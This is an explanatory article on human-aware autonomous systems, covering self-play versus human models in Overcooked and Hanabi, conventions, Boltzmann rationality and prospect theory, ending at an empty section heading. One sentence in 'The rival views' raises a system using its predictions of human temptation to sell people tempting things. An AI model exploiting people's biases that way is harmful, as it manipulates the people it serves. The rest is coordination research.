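# Human-aware autonomous systems: why agents that work with people may need models of human bias

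## Agents, partners and models of people

Human-aware autonomous systems are robots, vehicles and computer programs that take account of what the people around them will do. A car waiting to turn left across traffic has to predict whether an oncoming driver will brake for the yellow light or accelerate. A robot arm working beside someone at a table has to predict which cup they will reach for. The simplest prediction, that people will do whatever best serves their goals, is often wrong, and different people depart from it in the same ways. Psychologists call these predictable departures cognitive biases. Researchers disagree about how much an autonomous system needs to know about these biases, and some doubt that it needs a model of people at all.

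### Policies, partners and conventions

Much of the work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Reward is a number the program receives after each step, and the return is the sum of the rewards over one round of the task. The program follows a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each available action given what the program has observed so far. With two players, the return depends on both policies. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, write J(π, π′) for the expected return when one player follows π and the other follows π′. The cooperative games discussed here are common-payoff games, in which both players receive the same reward, so a mistake by either player lowers the reward for both.

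A best response to a partner is the policy that maximizes J, given what that partner does. A best response to a collection of partners is the policy with the highest average return across them. Sriraman and colleagues note that this policy may get a lower return with a given partner than a policy specialized for that partner would, because it has to work out during play which partner it has.

In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself, so it learns to maximise J(π, π). Population play gives it a slightly wider range of partners, but they are all still programs trained in the same population. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses a version that repeatedly draws pairs from a small population of agents and trains each pair together. It then replaces the worst performers with copies of the best and slightly alters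 the copies' training settings.

When a task has more than one good solution, partners can fail by choosing different ones. Drivers who all keep right can pass one another safely without knowing where anyone is going. Keeping left would work just as well, but one driver who keeps left while the rest keep right will cause a crash. A convention is a choice among equally good ways to coordinate that works only if both partners make it. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, trained groups of ten agents to reach their goals in a simulated traffic grid. Separate training runs settled on different sides of the road by chance. Agents earned high rewards with the partners they had trained with and lower rewards with agents from a run that had settled on the other side.

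A person who meets an agent for the first time is like a driver from another training run. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) study this problem in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with a partner never met in training, without practicing together first.

### Overcooked

Most of the experiments use a single game, which Carroll and colleagues built as a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a commercial video game about running a kitchen. Two cooks move around a grid. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for it to cook, fill a dish with the soup and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. At every timestep, each cook can move up, down, left or right, stand still, or "interact", whose effect depends on what the cook is facing. Onions and dishes never run out. Carroll and colleagues scored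 rounds of 400 timesteps, so a score is in effect a count of the soups delivered. During training, they also gave the agents small rewards for intermediate steps, such as putting an onion in the pot, and gradually phased these out.

Both players can see the whole kitchen, but they cannot talk to each other. The layout makes the game hard, and five kitchens have become standard. The last two columns of the table come from *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained ten agents separately by self-play in each kitchen, then scored each agent first with a copy of itself and then with the other nine.

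| Kitchen | Layout | What it tests | With own copy | With the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small shared space with a single pot | Staying out of each other's way | 259 | 257 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Two separate work areas, one better placed for onions, the other for serving | Dividing the work by who is better placed | 278 | 278 |
| Coordination Ring | A narrow loop | Moving round it in compatible directions | 214 | 96 |
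| Forced Coordination | A divided kitchen in which neither cook can serve a soup alone | Handing things over in a joint plan | 199 | 138 |
| Counter Circuit | A larger loop with narrow paths | Finding the less obvious plan of passing onions across the counter | 163 | 59 |

In the first two kitchens, an agent does as well with an unfamiliar program as with a copy of itself, so a high score there with a new artificial partner is weak evidence that it coordinates well. In the other three, scores differ between the methods. Scores also vary widely between pairings. In Counter Circuit the mean is 59 points with a standard deviation of 57, and some pairs failed completely. People are a harder test than unfamiliar programs. When Gessler and colleagues tested the agents that Carroll's group had put online, the agents failed even in Cramped Room once a human player left plates on several counters.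 Some stood in a corner, and others kept picking up an onion and putting it down again.

The kitchens also differ in how much they allow playing styles to vary. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) used a varied set of artificial partners and found distinct clusters of playing styles in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, but more uniform play in the other three kitchens. Scores from different papers may not be directly comparable, since *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) notes that the game has several versions that differ vastly in difficulty.

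### Forward and inverse models

A human model is any rule or program that predicts what a person will do in a given situation. It can be one line of algebra or a large neural network. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, distinguish forward models from inverse models. A forward model starts from assumptions about a person's beliefs and goals and predicts their actions. An inverse model infers the beliefs and goals from the actions. A self-driving car at a junction mainly needs a forward model, while a household assistant that has to learn what its owner wants also needs an inverse model.

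A system can predict a person's behavior accurately and still be wrong about what that person values. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A system that predicts this person will smoke tomorrow will nearly always be right. If it concludes that the person values smoking, it is mistaken, and no amount of further data on daily smoking will reveal the mistake.

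Engineers want a forward model to be accurate and to work in situations nobody has studied. Ho and Griffiths describe the field's history as alternating between these aims. The theory that people maximise expected utility (the value of each outcome, weighted by its probability) yields a prediction for any situation, but psychologists led by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed from the 1970s onwards that people systematically violate it. They identified many specific biases. Accounting for these improves predictions where a known bias applies, but in a new setting it is hard to tell which bias will dominate.

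### The noisily rational model

The usual compromise keeps the rational theory and adds random error. Under the noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality, a person chooses action a with probability

P(a) = exp(θ·R(a)) / Σ exp(θ·R(a′)),

where R(a) is the reward the person can expect from the action, the sum runs over all the available actions a′, and θ, which is zero or more, sets how reliably the person picks the best one. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, attribute the noise to limits such as short time and limited computing power in the head.

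Suppose somebody on a lunch break can go to a nearby donut shop (reward 2), walk to an identical shop farther away (reward 1) or skip lunch (reward 0). With θ = 1, the three weights are e² ≈ 7.39, e ≈ 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each weight by that total gives the middle row below.

| θ | Near shop | Far shop | No lunch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
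| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |

At θ = 0 the person is equally likely to choose any option, and as θ grows the model approaches perfect rationality. Only differences in reward affect the choice, so adding the same constant to all three rewards leaves the odds of the near shop against the far one at e^θ to 1. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling θ, so a value of θ is meaningful only relative to the units of reward.

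The formula also cannot make a worse option more likely than a better one, whatever θ is. Kwon and colleagues give the example of a choice between $100 for certain and an 80% chance of $130. The gamble is worth $104 on average, so if reward is just money, the model predicts at least an even chance that a person will take it. Most people take the $100. One response is to replace the formula with one designed for risky choices, such as cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort both the value and the probability of outcomes. Another is to keep the formula and change the rewards, on the ground that these people dislike risk and are not making a mistake. The choices alone do not show whether the dislike of risk is a bias or a preference.

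### One action, four explanations

Evans and colleagues built an experiment around this kind of ambiguity. On a small street map, a walker sets out along the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, turns off on the way, and eats at a donut shop, the farther of two branches of the same store. At least four things could explain the detour.

The walker's choice could be random error, in which case the walker will probably do something else tomorrow. It could come from limited knowledge. The walker may not know that the nearer branch is open, and learning this would change the choice. It could reflect an unusual preference, for the second branch or for a longer walk, and then there is nothing to correct. Or it could come from a cognitive bias. The walker wanted the cafe but gave in when close to the donuts, and will give in again on the same route. Evans and colleagues model this last case with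 a discount that falls steeply over short delays. A person with such a discount takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, and then switches to the $100 when day 30 arrives.

When 31 people explained the detour in their own words, they favoured missing knowledge and preference over temptation. In another experiment, people first saw two earlier trips that pointed to a liking for the cafe, and they knew that the walker was well informed about the shops. They rated temptation highest. The route was much the same in both experiments, so the difference came mostly from what the observers knew beforehand. A machine that watches people also needs such background knowledge to tell these explanations apart, and the explanation affects how it should help. A helpful assistant would tell the uninformed walker about the nearer shop, leave the one with unusual tastes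 alone, and perhaps suggest a different route to the one who gives in to temptation.

### The call for human-aware systems

Roboticists were using the term "human-aware" by 2006. In *Toward Human-Aware Robot Task Planning*, Alami, Clodic and colleagues (2006) set out to build planners that explicitly account for people's abilities and the constraints their presence imposes. Cirillo, Karlsson and Saffiotti (2009), in *A Human-Aware Robot Task Planner*, considered household robots, which have to plan around what the person in the home is doing. Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues (2017), in *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming*, classified robots by how much they model. The simplest react to their sensors. Goal-based robots predict the effects of their own actions, proactive ones also model their teammates' goals and knowledge, and social ones model what the teammates expect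 of them. In one of their rescue scenarios, a robot infers that its human partner needs a medical kit and doesn't know where to find one. The robot is too busy to deliver its own kit, so it leaves it in a hallway where it expects the partner to pass.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, made the case to the wider field in February 2018, in his presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In the published version, *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019), Kambhampati observes that AI's celebrated successes had come far from people, like the Mars rovers, or against them, like the chess program Deep Blue. Where people and programs did work together, the people had to be "AI-aware" and make up for the program's limits. Part of the reluctance to change this came from a worry that the humans would end up doing the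 intelligent work, which would be a kind of cheating.

Kambhampati proposes that an agent should carry two models besides its model of the task. One describes the person's goals and capabilities, and the agent uses it to offer help or keep out of the way. The other describes what the person believes about the agent. If debris blocks the route that a rescue commander expects a robot to take, the robot can clear the debris and take that route, or take another and tell the commander why. Much of this work assumes that the agent already has the models it needs. It also describes people by what they want and can do, without specifying how they will err.

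### The rival views

Some researchers use the noisily rational model because they consider it good enough and easy to compute with. Others build known biases into the model, as Kwon and colleagues do with attitudes to risk. A third approach is to learn the model from recorded human behavior. In a 2019 experiment by Carroll and colleagues, an agent trained with such a model scored higher when paired with real people than agents trained only with each other. Strouse and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, use no human model. They train many agents by self-play, keep copies from early in training to stand in for less skilled partners, and then train a new agent as a best response to the whole collection.

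Three questions divide these views. The first is whether self-play on a large enough scale produces agents that can cope with people anyway, which would make human models unnecessary. The second, about inverse models, is how badly a system misjudges what people want when its model of how they choose is wrong. The third is how an accurate model of people will be used, since a system that can predict where somebody will give in to temptation can use the prediction to help that person or to sell them something tempting, such as donuts.

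## Why agents trained only with each other fail with people

Programs trained by self-play have beaten human experts at games such as Go and Dota without playing against people in training. Carroll and colleagues argued in 2019 that the same method would not produce good partners, because those games are competitive, and a person's mistakes help a program that is competing with them but hurt one that is cooperating with them.

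### What a mistake costs

Carroll and colleagues make the point with two small game trees. In each, the agent chooses left or right, and then the person does. The first game is zero-sum. Whatever the agent gains, the person loses, so the person's best move is the one that leaves the agent with the least. The agent works out the person's best reply to each of its moves and goes right, where that reply leaves it with 3. If the person makes the wrong move there, the agent gets 7. It cannot get less than 3, because it planned for the person's best reply.

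Lerer and Peysakhovich give the general reason. If self-play converges, it converges to an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing policy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium policy is also a minimax policy, which guarantees the best possible worst-case result. This guarantee holds even if the agent doesn't know whom it is playing, though a good model of the opponent's weaknesses might let it win by more.

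The second tree is a common-payoff game. The agent assumes the person will make the correct move, so it goes left, which is the best choice with such a partner and would get the pair 8. The person makes the other move, and both get 1, the worst result in the tree.

How far the agent should rely on its partner depends on how often the partner errs. As an illustration (the number is not from the paper), suppose that going right would earn the pair 5 whatever the person did. If the person errs with probability p, going left is worth

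8(1 − p) + 1·p = 8 − 7p

on average. This is more than 5 only if p is below 3/7, or about 43%. With a partner who errs half the time, going left is worth 4.5, and the agent should take the safe 5. An agent trained with copies of itself has met only partners that almost never err at this point, so it goes left every time. A single number, p, would be enough of a human model to correct it.

Mixed teams of people and self-play agents have done well in Dota and in a capture-the-flag game, but Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may be because the agents were so good individually. An agent that can win most fights alone doesn't have to coordinate much with its teammates.

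### Signals that only a copy understands

Cooperation can also fail when nobody makes a mistake, as when two drivers have learned to drive on different sides of the road. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that the guarantee no longer holds when a game has several equilibria and the agent must play with partners it didn't train with.

Researchers have studied this most closely in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give a limited number of hints about color or rank. Carroll and colleagues cite agents that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play, which no person would immediately understand. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) notes that the meaning of an action can vary unpredictably from one training run to the next. Hu and colleagues tested one strong type of Hanabi agent that played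 well with its own copies but failed with every other agent of the same type. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) observes that self-play can also pass over conventions that people find more intuitive.

A drop in score shows that two players' conventions differ, but not what those conventions are. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measured conventions more directly. Each time someone plays a card in Hanabi, the literal meaning of the hints they have received and the cards they can see determine the exact probability that the play will fail. If plays fail less often than this predicts, the partners are probably conveying more than the literal content of their hints. In 425 games between people on an online platform, plays failed 26 percentage points less often than predicted. For a series of agents trained to read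 progressively more into their partners' past actions, the gap rose from about 2 points at the first level to 22 at the fifth.

In most situations the people and the more advanced agents had similar margins. The biggest difference was in hints about one card that were meant to get the partner to play another. When people played a card just after a color hint about a different one, their margin was 61 points, compared with 14 for the fifth-level agents, which rarely made such plays. Those agents still scored higher than the people on average, 24.2 against 18.5, so a high score is not evidence that an agent would understand a human partner's hints. The people came from a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, and casual players may use fewer.

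Language models have a similar problem. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), pairs of players spent 50 rounds together, taking turns describing abstract tangram figures for the other to identify. Some pairs were two people, some were two copies of GPT-5, and some were mixed. The human pairs and the GPT-5 pairs learned to form conventions, but the mixed pairs did not.

### Why a population converges

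Population play gives each agent more than one partner. Carroll and colleagues used a population of three, all with the same network architecture.

A small invented example shows why the variety doesn't last. Three agents pass one another in a corridor, and a pair earns 1 if both keep to the same side and 0 if they collide. Two keep right and the third keeps left. Each right-keeper passes one partner and collides with the other, so it averages 1/2. The left-keeper collides with both and averages 0. Its training pushes it to switch, since it can only earn a reward by keeping right. If it doesn't switch in time, the selection step replaces it, as the lowest scorer, with a copy of one of the others. Either way, all three end up keeping right. If two of them had started on the left, all three would have ended up keeping left.

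The agents earn their reward by playing well together, and the quickest way to do that is to share a convention. A bigger population starts with more variety, but the same reward pushes its agents toward a shared convention too. Later methods avoid this by training the partners separately and then freezing them.

### The 2019 experiment

Carroll and colleagues tested whether agents trained with a model of people would do better with people than agents trained only with each other. They first recorded pairs of people playing in the five kitchens. The players came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers discarded games that ended early or in which the pair scored less than one person could have alone. This left 12 to 17 games per kitchen, each about 1,200 timesteps long.

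For each kitchen, the researchers divided the games at random into two sets and trained a model on each by behavior cloning. This method treats imitation as a classification problem, in which the model predicts which of six actions the person took in a given state of the kitchen. Because they had so little data, they used a small network and gave it 64 hand-picked features, such as the position of the nearest onion relative to the player. One clone served as a training partner, and the other, called the human proxy, stood in for people in the tests. Because the two clones learned from different games, an agent that trained with the first and did well with the second had learned more than the quirks of one clone.

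The clones were crude, and some got stuck repeating an action that changed nothing, such as walking into each other. The researchers therefore made them take a random action after three timesteps in the same place. When paired with copies of themselves, most of the clones scored about as well as an average person in the first three kitchens, but well below that in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

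The tests compared these agents, each paired with the human proxy:

| Agent | How it was built | Partner it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Reinforcement learning with its own copies | A copy of itself |
| Population play | Reinforcement learning in a population of three | One of the other agents |
| Joint planner | Computes a near-optimal plan for both cooks, takes one step and plans again | A near-optimal cook |
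| Human-aware learner | Reinforcement learning with the training clone | The training clone |
| Human-aware planner | Plans around the training clone's predicted moves | The training clone |
| Imitator | The training clone itself | None |

When the human-aware learner trained with a competent clone from the start, it tended to let the clone do the work and never learned to cook. In every kitchen except Forced Coordination, where neither cook can score alone, the researchers therefore trained it first with copies of itself and gradually replaced them with the clone.

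They also trained a "gold standard" agent with the human proxy. Its score is an estimate of how well any agent could do with that partner. Two self-play agents together outscored the gold standard agent and the proxy, because the proxy makes mistakes that no partner can fully make up for. If a self-play agent scored lower than the gold standard agent with the same proxy, the difference came from how the self-play agent played with the proxy, not from the proxy's mistakes.

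The self-play and population-play agents did very well with their usual partners and far worse with the proxy. They struggled to match even the imitator, which had learned only to copy people. The human-aware learner beat them and came closer to the gold standard. A crude clone of human play, built from about eight games, was enough to produce this improvement.

The results for planners were more complicated, and they cover only two kitchens because planning took so much computation. The joint planner outscored the self-play agents when paired with its own copy but did badly with the proxy, largely because it planned for a partner who moved without delay, and people are slower. A planner with the exact proxy as its human model did well. The human-aware planner, which had the other clone as its model, did much worse and often got stuck in a loop until the end of the game. The researchers had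 made every program deterministic to keep the computation manageable, so nothing broke the loop. The planning test therefore supports human models only when the model is exactly right, which no model of a real person will be. The learner did better than the planner with an approximate model, perhaps because its training partner sometimes acted at random, so it never learned to rely on one exact reply.

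### The study with people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people on Mechanical Turk. Each person played all five kitchens with one of three agents (self-play, population play or the human-aware learner), so about 20 people played with each agent. The type of agent significantly affected the score (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). The human-aware learner scored higher than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-play agent (p < .01). It was ahead in three kitchens and about level with the better of the other agents in the remaining two. In some kitchens, it and its human partner outscored pairs of people.

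The clones were also much better than the self-play and population-play agents at predicting what people would do. This fits the explanation from the game trees, since an agent trained with copies of itself is in effect using itself as its model of people.

The effect was weaker than in simulation, and it depends partly on which games are included. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games in which people did nothing, the recording was too short, or the player seemed to be testing the agent, for example by standing in its way. With those games included, the effect of agent type was smaller (F(2,250) = 4.10, which gives p ≈ .02, though the paper reports p < .01), and the advantage over self-play was no longer significant (p = .06). Removing idle players and short recordings is reasonable. Removing obstructive players is harder to justify, since a robot in a home or a shop will also meet people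 who get in its way to see what it does.

### What went wrong in the kitchens

The researchers saw several failures with both the proxy and real people, though they call their explanations speculative. In Asymmetric Advantages, which has two pots, the self-play agents learned to use only the top one because their copies did the same. People use both, and an agent would wait for its partner to deliver a soup from the top pot while the partner was filling the bottom one. The human-aware learner used whichever pot suited the situation.

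In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population-play agents usually settled on one direction of travel, clockwise or counterclockwise, for each part of the job. People had no fixed direction, and when one met an agent head-on, the agent kept walking into them until they gave way. The human-aware learner did this only some of the time. When carrying a plate to collect a soup, it took the shorter route even if someone was in the way, but when carrying onions, it tended to adapt to the person's route.

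The habits could be very small. In Cramped Room, the self-play and population-play agents always delivered a soup by moving right and then down, even when a person standing in the top right corner blocked that path and going down first would have worked just as well.

In another example, a person is standing near the plates and a finished soup, while the agent faces a pot that still needs an onion. The layout makes it easier for the person to bring onions and for the agent to deliver soup, so the best plan is for the person to turn round and fetch an onion. Most observers would guess that the person is about to pick up a plate instead. An agent that assumes its partner acts optimally expects the person to fetch the onion, so it heads for a plate too, and nobody brings the onion.

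### People adapt to the agent

Carroll and colleagues suggest that the gap between the agents narrowed with real people because people adapt. In Cramped Room, players noticed the agent's fixed delivery route and stayed out of the corner, while the human proxy could not learn the route and kept blocking it. Adapting helps most with agents that have the oddest habits, so it would raise the self-play agents' scores more than the human-aware learner's.

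This is plausible, but the experiment also allows other explanations. The two clones came from the same method and the same pool of players, so the training clone was almost certainly a better model of the proxy than of a new person. The human-aware learner would then have lost some of its advantage with real people even if nobody had adapted. The agents in the simulations also differed from those in the study with people, because the researchers later improved the training settings and updated the simulation results but didn't repeat the study.

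If people get better at working around a rigid agent, the team's score should rise with practice. McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, had 23 people play 20 rounds of Cramped Room with a self-play agent, and 18 pairs of people play 20 rounds together. The pairs of people improved steadily. The people playing with the agent delivered a growing share of the soups themselves, but their teams' scores didn't change significantly. McDonald and Gonzalez think these people probably kept learning, and that the scores didn't reflect it because the agent could do most of the job alone. But the mixed teams still had room to improve, since two copies of the agent delivered about 7.5 soups a round, well above what the mixed teams managed.

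The result counts against the idea that people gradually make up for a rigid partner. But they may do most of their adapting within the first round, which a comparison between rounds would miss. The study also used Cramped Room, the kitchen that requires the least coordination, and no group played with a human-aware agent. McDonald and Gonzalez present the study as a demonstration of their software.

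People still seem to adapt to a partner more reliably than current programs do. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026) compared people, language models and agents that operate a computer in a timing game with five types of partner. Only people's success rate rose during the game with all five types, although the improvement was clear with only two. In a mixed team, the person is therefore likely to do most of the adjusting. Kambhampati made a similar complaint, that people had to be "AI-aware". The human-aware learner of 2019 could not take advantage of people's ability to adapt, because the clone it trained with never changed its behavior.

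A proxy that cannot adapt may make self-play agents look worse than they would be with people. Proxies also leave out much of what people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found that in three of the kitchens, clones covered only part of the range of routes people took. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* reports that 58% of the actions in the human recordings are "do nothing", so a clone left to itself stands still most of the time. Some later researchers removed that action from their clones. Results with a proxy therefore depend partly on how its makers handled the "do nothing" action.

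### Does the clone help only because it is random?

Carroll and colleagues discuss an objection to their experiment. The clones make random moves, which makes them more erratic than self-play agents, so an agent that trains with a clone sees a wider range of situations. The human-aware learner may have benefited only from this variety, in which case any erratic partner would have worked as well, human-like or not.

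Gessler and colleagues built a toy game in which agents trained only with each other fail with new partners. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. A numbered light bulb comes on, and whether its number is odd or even always shows which animal Alice saw. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. Every button works, so the players don't need to agree on which to use. But ten pairs trained by self-play failed when the researchers swapped their partners, because each Bob had learned about only the few bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with all ten Alices.

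Carroll and colleagues offer two replies. The first, that population play also exposes agents to more variety and didn't help, is weak because three agents that converge on the same habits provide little variety. The second is better. A planner works out what to do from whatever situation it is in, so it can't fail because a situation is unfamiliar. The joint planner still did badly with the proxy, and planning with an exact model of the proxy fixed the problem. A more direct test, which Carroll and colleagues don't report, would be to train an agent with a partner that was as erratic as the clone but not modeled on people.

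Gessler and colleagues came close to one in the original kitchens. They had ten self-play agents play in every possible pairing, saved every tenth state, and started each training round from a saved state picked at random. They repeated the collection ten times during training. Each agent still trained only with copies of itself, so it could not learn the others' conventions, but it practiced in the situations that an unfamiliar partner creates. The table gives the average scores in the three kitchens where ordinary self-play agents had trouble with unfamiliar partners.

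| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play, own copy | Ordinary self-play, others | Varied starts, own copy | Varied starts, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The varied starts nearly closed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners in Forced Coordination and more than halved it in Counter Circuit. Gessler and colleagues conclude that agents fail with unfamiliar partners in these kitchens mostly because they reach situations they have never seen, and less because their conventions clash. This strongly supports the objection for artificial partners. But the researchers did not test these agents with people, whose habits may lead to situations that no pairing of self-play agents produces.

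Varied starts helped much less in new kitchens that Gessler and colleagues designed, where only one cook can see which recipe to make and wrong deliveries lose points. In one kitchen, where the cooks have to work out a set of signals as they play, agents trained with varied starts scored 161 with copies of themselves and −55 with agents from other training runs. They had invented private signals, such as putting a particular ingredient on the middle counter, which partners from other training runs misread or ignored.

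Carroll and colleagues had conceded in 2019 that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost score. They proposed training one agent on arbitrary kitchens, hoping it would have to learn the same general habits as people. Agents since trained this way still develop their own conventions. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained agents separately, each on many computer-generated kitchens, then compared what they did in the same spot in Counter Circuit. When holding an onion just below the right-hand pot and facing left, some agents moved on to the left and others turned to the pot. In a simpler game, where both players score only if they go to the same one of two goals, agents trained on many layouts coped well with new goal positions but scored lower with a new partner.

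## Building known biases into the agent's model of people

The simplest alternative to using other programs to model people is the noisily rational model, which adds random error to rational choice. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) lists mobile robots, self-driving cars and robot arms that already use it. A more elaborate model of human bias has to predict people well enough to justify its extra complexity.

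### The case for random error

The noisily rational formula comes from mathematical psychology. R. Duncan Luce proposed that people choose each option with probability proportional to its desirability. If desirability grows exponentially with reward, Luce's rule becomes the noisily rational formula.

The model has only one number to estimate, θ. It also needs the rewards, but engineers already know those in many tasks, such as Overcooked. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) compares this approach with imitating recorded behavior. Imitation requires researchers to collect and clean data in the setting where the robot will work, and what the robot learns there may not carry over to another setting. A reward-based model tends to transfer better, and robots have used one to help a person reach a goal the robots didn't know in advance, with no data except the person's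 actions during the task.

Allowing for human error also keeps a robot from becoming certain too soon. Suppose a robot is trying to work out which of two doors someone is walking toward. If it assumes perfect rationality, one stray step permanently rules out the intended door. If it instead assumes that each step is toward the intended door 90% of the time, a stray step lowers that door's probability from 50% to 10%, but three steps toward it then raise the probability to 99%.

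The model is also fairly accurate when one option is clearly better. In a study by Kwon and colleagues, drivers given such choices took the better option in 93% of trials.

### What no value of θ can do

The model breaks down when most people choose the worse option. Let a be the better of two options and b the worse, and let d = R(a) − R(b), which is positive. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula for P(b) by exp(θ·R(b)) gives

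P(b) = 1 / (1 + exp(θ·d)).

Since θ is zero or more, exp(θ·d) is at least 1. The denominator is then at least 2, so P(b) is at most one half. It equals one half only when θ = 0.

If 84% of people choose the worse option, the model's best fit is θ = 0, which predicts 50%. More data will not improve the prediction. A negative θ would raise the prediction above 50%, but the model would then predict that people prefer the worse option in every choice, including the easy ones.

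*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) lets the predicted rate of human error vary with the situation. The proof still applies to each situation separately, so the limit remains.

### Cumulative prospect theory

To predict that most people will choose the worse option, a model has to change how it values the options. Kwon and colleagues use cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman developed in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992) from their earlier work on risky choices. The theory first changes the value assigned to each outcome.

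People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, such as what they have now. The value function is

v(x) = x^α for a gain, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for a loss.

When α and β are below 1, each additional dollar matters less than the one before. When λ is above 1, losses count for more than gains of the same size (loss aversion). Tversky and Kahneman estimated these numbers from 25 graduate students, who each spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts. The median exponent was 0.88 for both gains and losses, and the median λ was 2.25. With these values, a gain of $100 counts as 57.5, a gain of $200 as 105.9 and a loss of $100 as −129.5. The students wanted a possible gain of about $202 before they would accept an even chance of losing $100.

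The second step replaces each probability p with a decision weight. For gains, the weight is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

The formula for losses is the same, but with a different parameter, δ. The median estimates were γ = 0.61 and δ = 0.69. With γ = 0.61, the weights are as follows:

| Stated probability of a gain | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
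| Decision weight | 13% | 19% | 26% | 42% | 61% | 71% | 79% |

People act as if small probabilities were larger than they are, and large ones smaller. In the experiment, a 5% chance of $100 was worth $14 to the median student, and a 95% chance was worth $78.

When a gamble has several possible gains, the theory ranks them from best to worst. The weight of each gain is w(the chance of doing at least this well) minus w(the chance of doing better). Suppose a gamble offers a 10% chance of $100, a 10% chance of $50 and otherwise nothing. Since w(10%) is 19% and w(20%) is 26%, the $100 gets a weight of 19% and the $50 gets only 7%, although the two are equally likely. The 1979 version of the theory weighted each probability separately, so it could predict that someone would choose a gamble that was never better than another and sometimes worse. Using cumulative probabilities prevents this.

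In the last step, the choice rule, Kwon and colleagues multiply each value by its weight and add up the results to get a distorted reward for each option, which replaces the true reward in the noisily rational formula. In this model, people still make random errors, but the option they choose most often may now be the worse one. The model has six parameters (α, β, λ, γ, δ and θ), while the noisily rational model has one. Setting the first five to 1 gives the noisily rational model, so with suitable parameters the new model can fit any set of choices at least as well.

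The theory's main prediction is a fourfold pattern. People avoid risk when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely, and they take risks when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely. This would explain why the same person might buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Tversky and Kahneman found the whole pattern in 22 of the 25 students.

### The yellow-light survey

Kwon and colleagues first tested the theory on the left turn at a yellow light. They asked 30 people on Mechanical Turk to imagine driving the oncoming car, a rental that was due back. Running a red light would cost $500, but stopping would make them late, which also carried a fine. The light turned red either 5% or 95% of the time. The researchers also varied how much people knew about the odds and whether they had to decide within eight seconds.

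Most people stopped in every condition. Stopping was the better choice when the light nearly always turned red but the worse one when it rarely did.

The researchers fitted both models to these choices and measured the error by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the predicted shares match the actual ones and grows as they differ more. They report its logarithm, and lower is better. The prospect-theory model averaged −5.7 and the noisily rational model −3.3. Near an even split, those scores mean the predictions missed the true share by about 4 and 14 percentage points, respectively. The prospect-theory model's whole advantage came from the condition in which the light rarely turned red. According to the fitted model, drivers in that condition overestimated both the chance of a red light and how bad it would be to run it.

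The comparison shows that prospect theory can describe these choices, but it is weak evidence that the theory would predict new ones. Kwon and colleagues scored each model on the same choices they had fitted it to, and a model with six parameters can easily match a single percentage. The difference was highly significant (t(239) = −11.5, p < .001), but there were only 30 people. The number 239 appears to come from the 30 sets of parameter values that the researchers drew for each fitted model, so the test provides little evidence about whether the result would hold for other drivers.

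The survey also didn't find the behavior that makes the left turn dangerous, which is a driver speeding up when the car expects them to stop. These drivers stopped when the noisily rational model expected them to speed up. A car using that model would have waited unnecessarily, which is inefficient but safe. Kwon and colleagues covered the dangerous case with simulated aggressive drivers, whom only the prospect-theory model could fit. Stopping was a mistake if only the fines count, but a driver who also worried about a crash may have had good reason to stop.

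### Building towers with a robot

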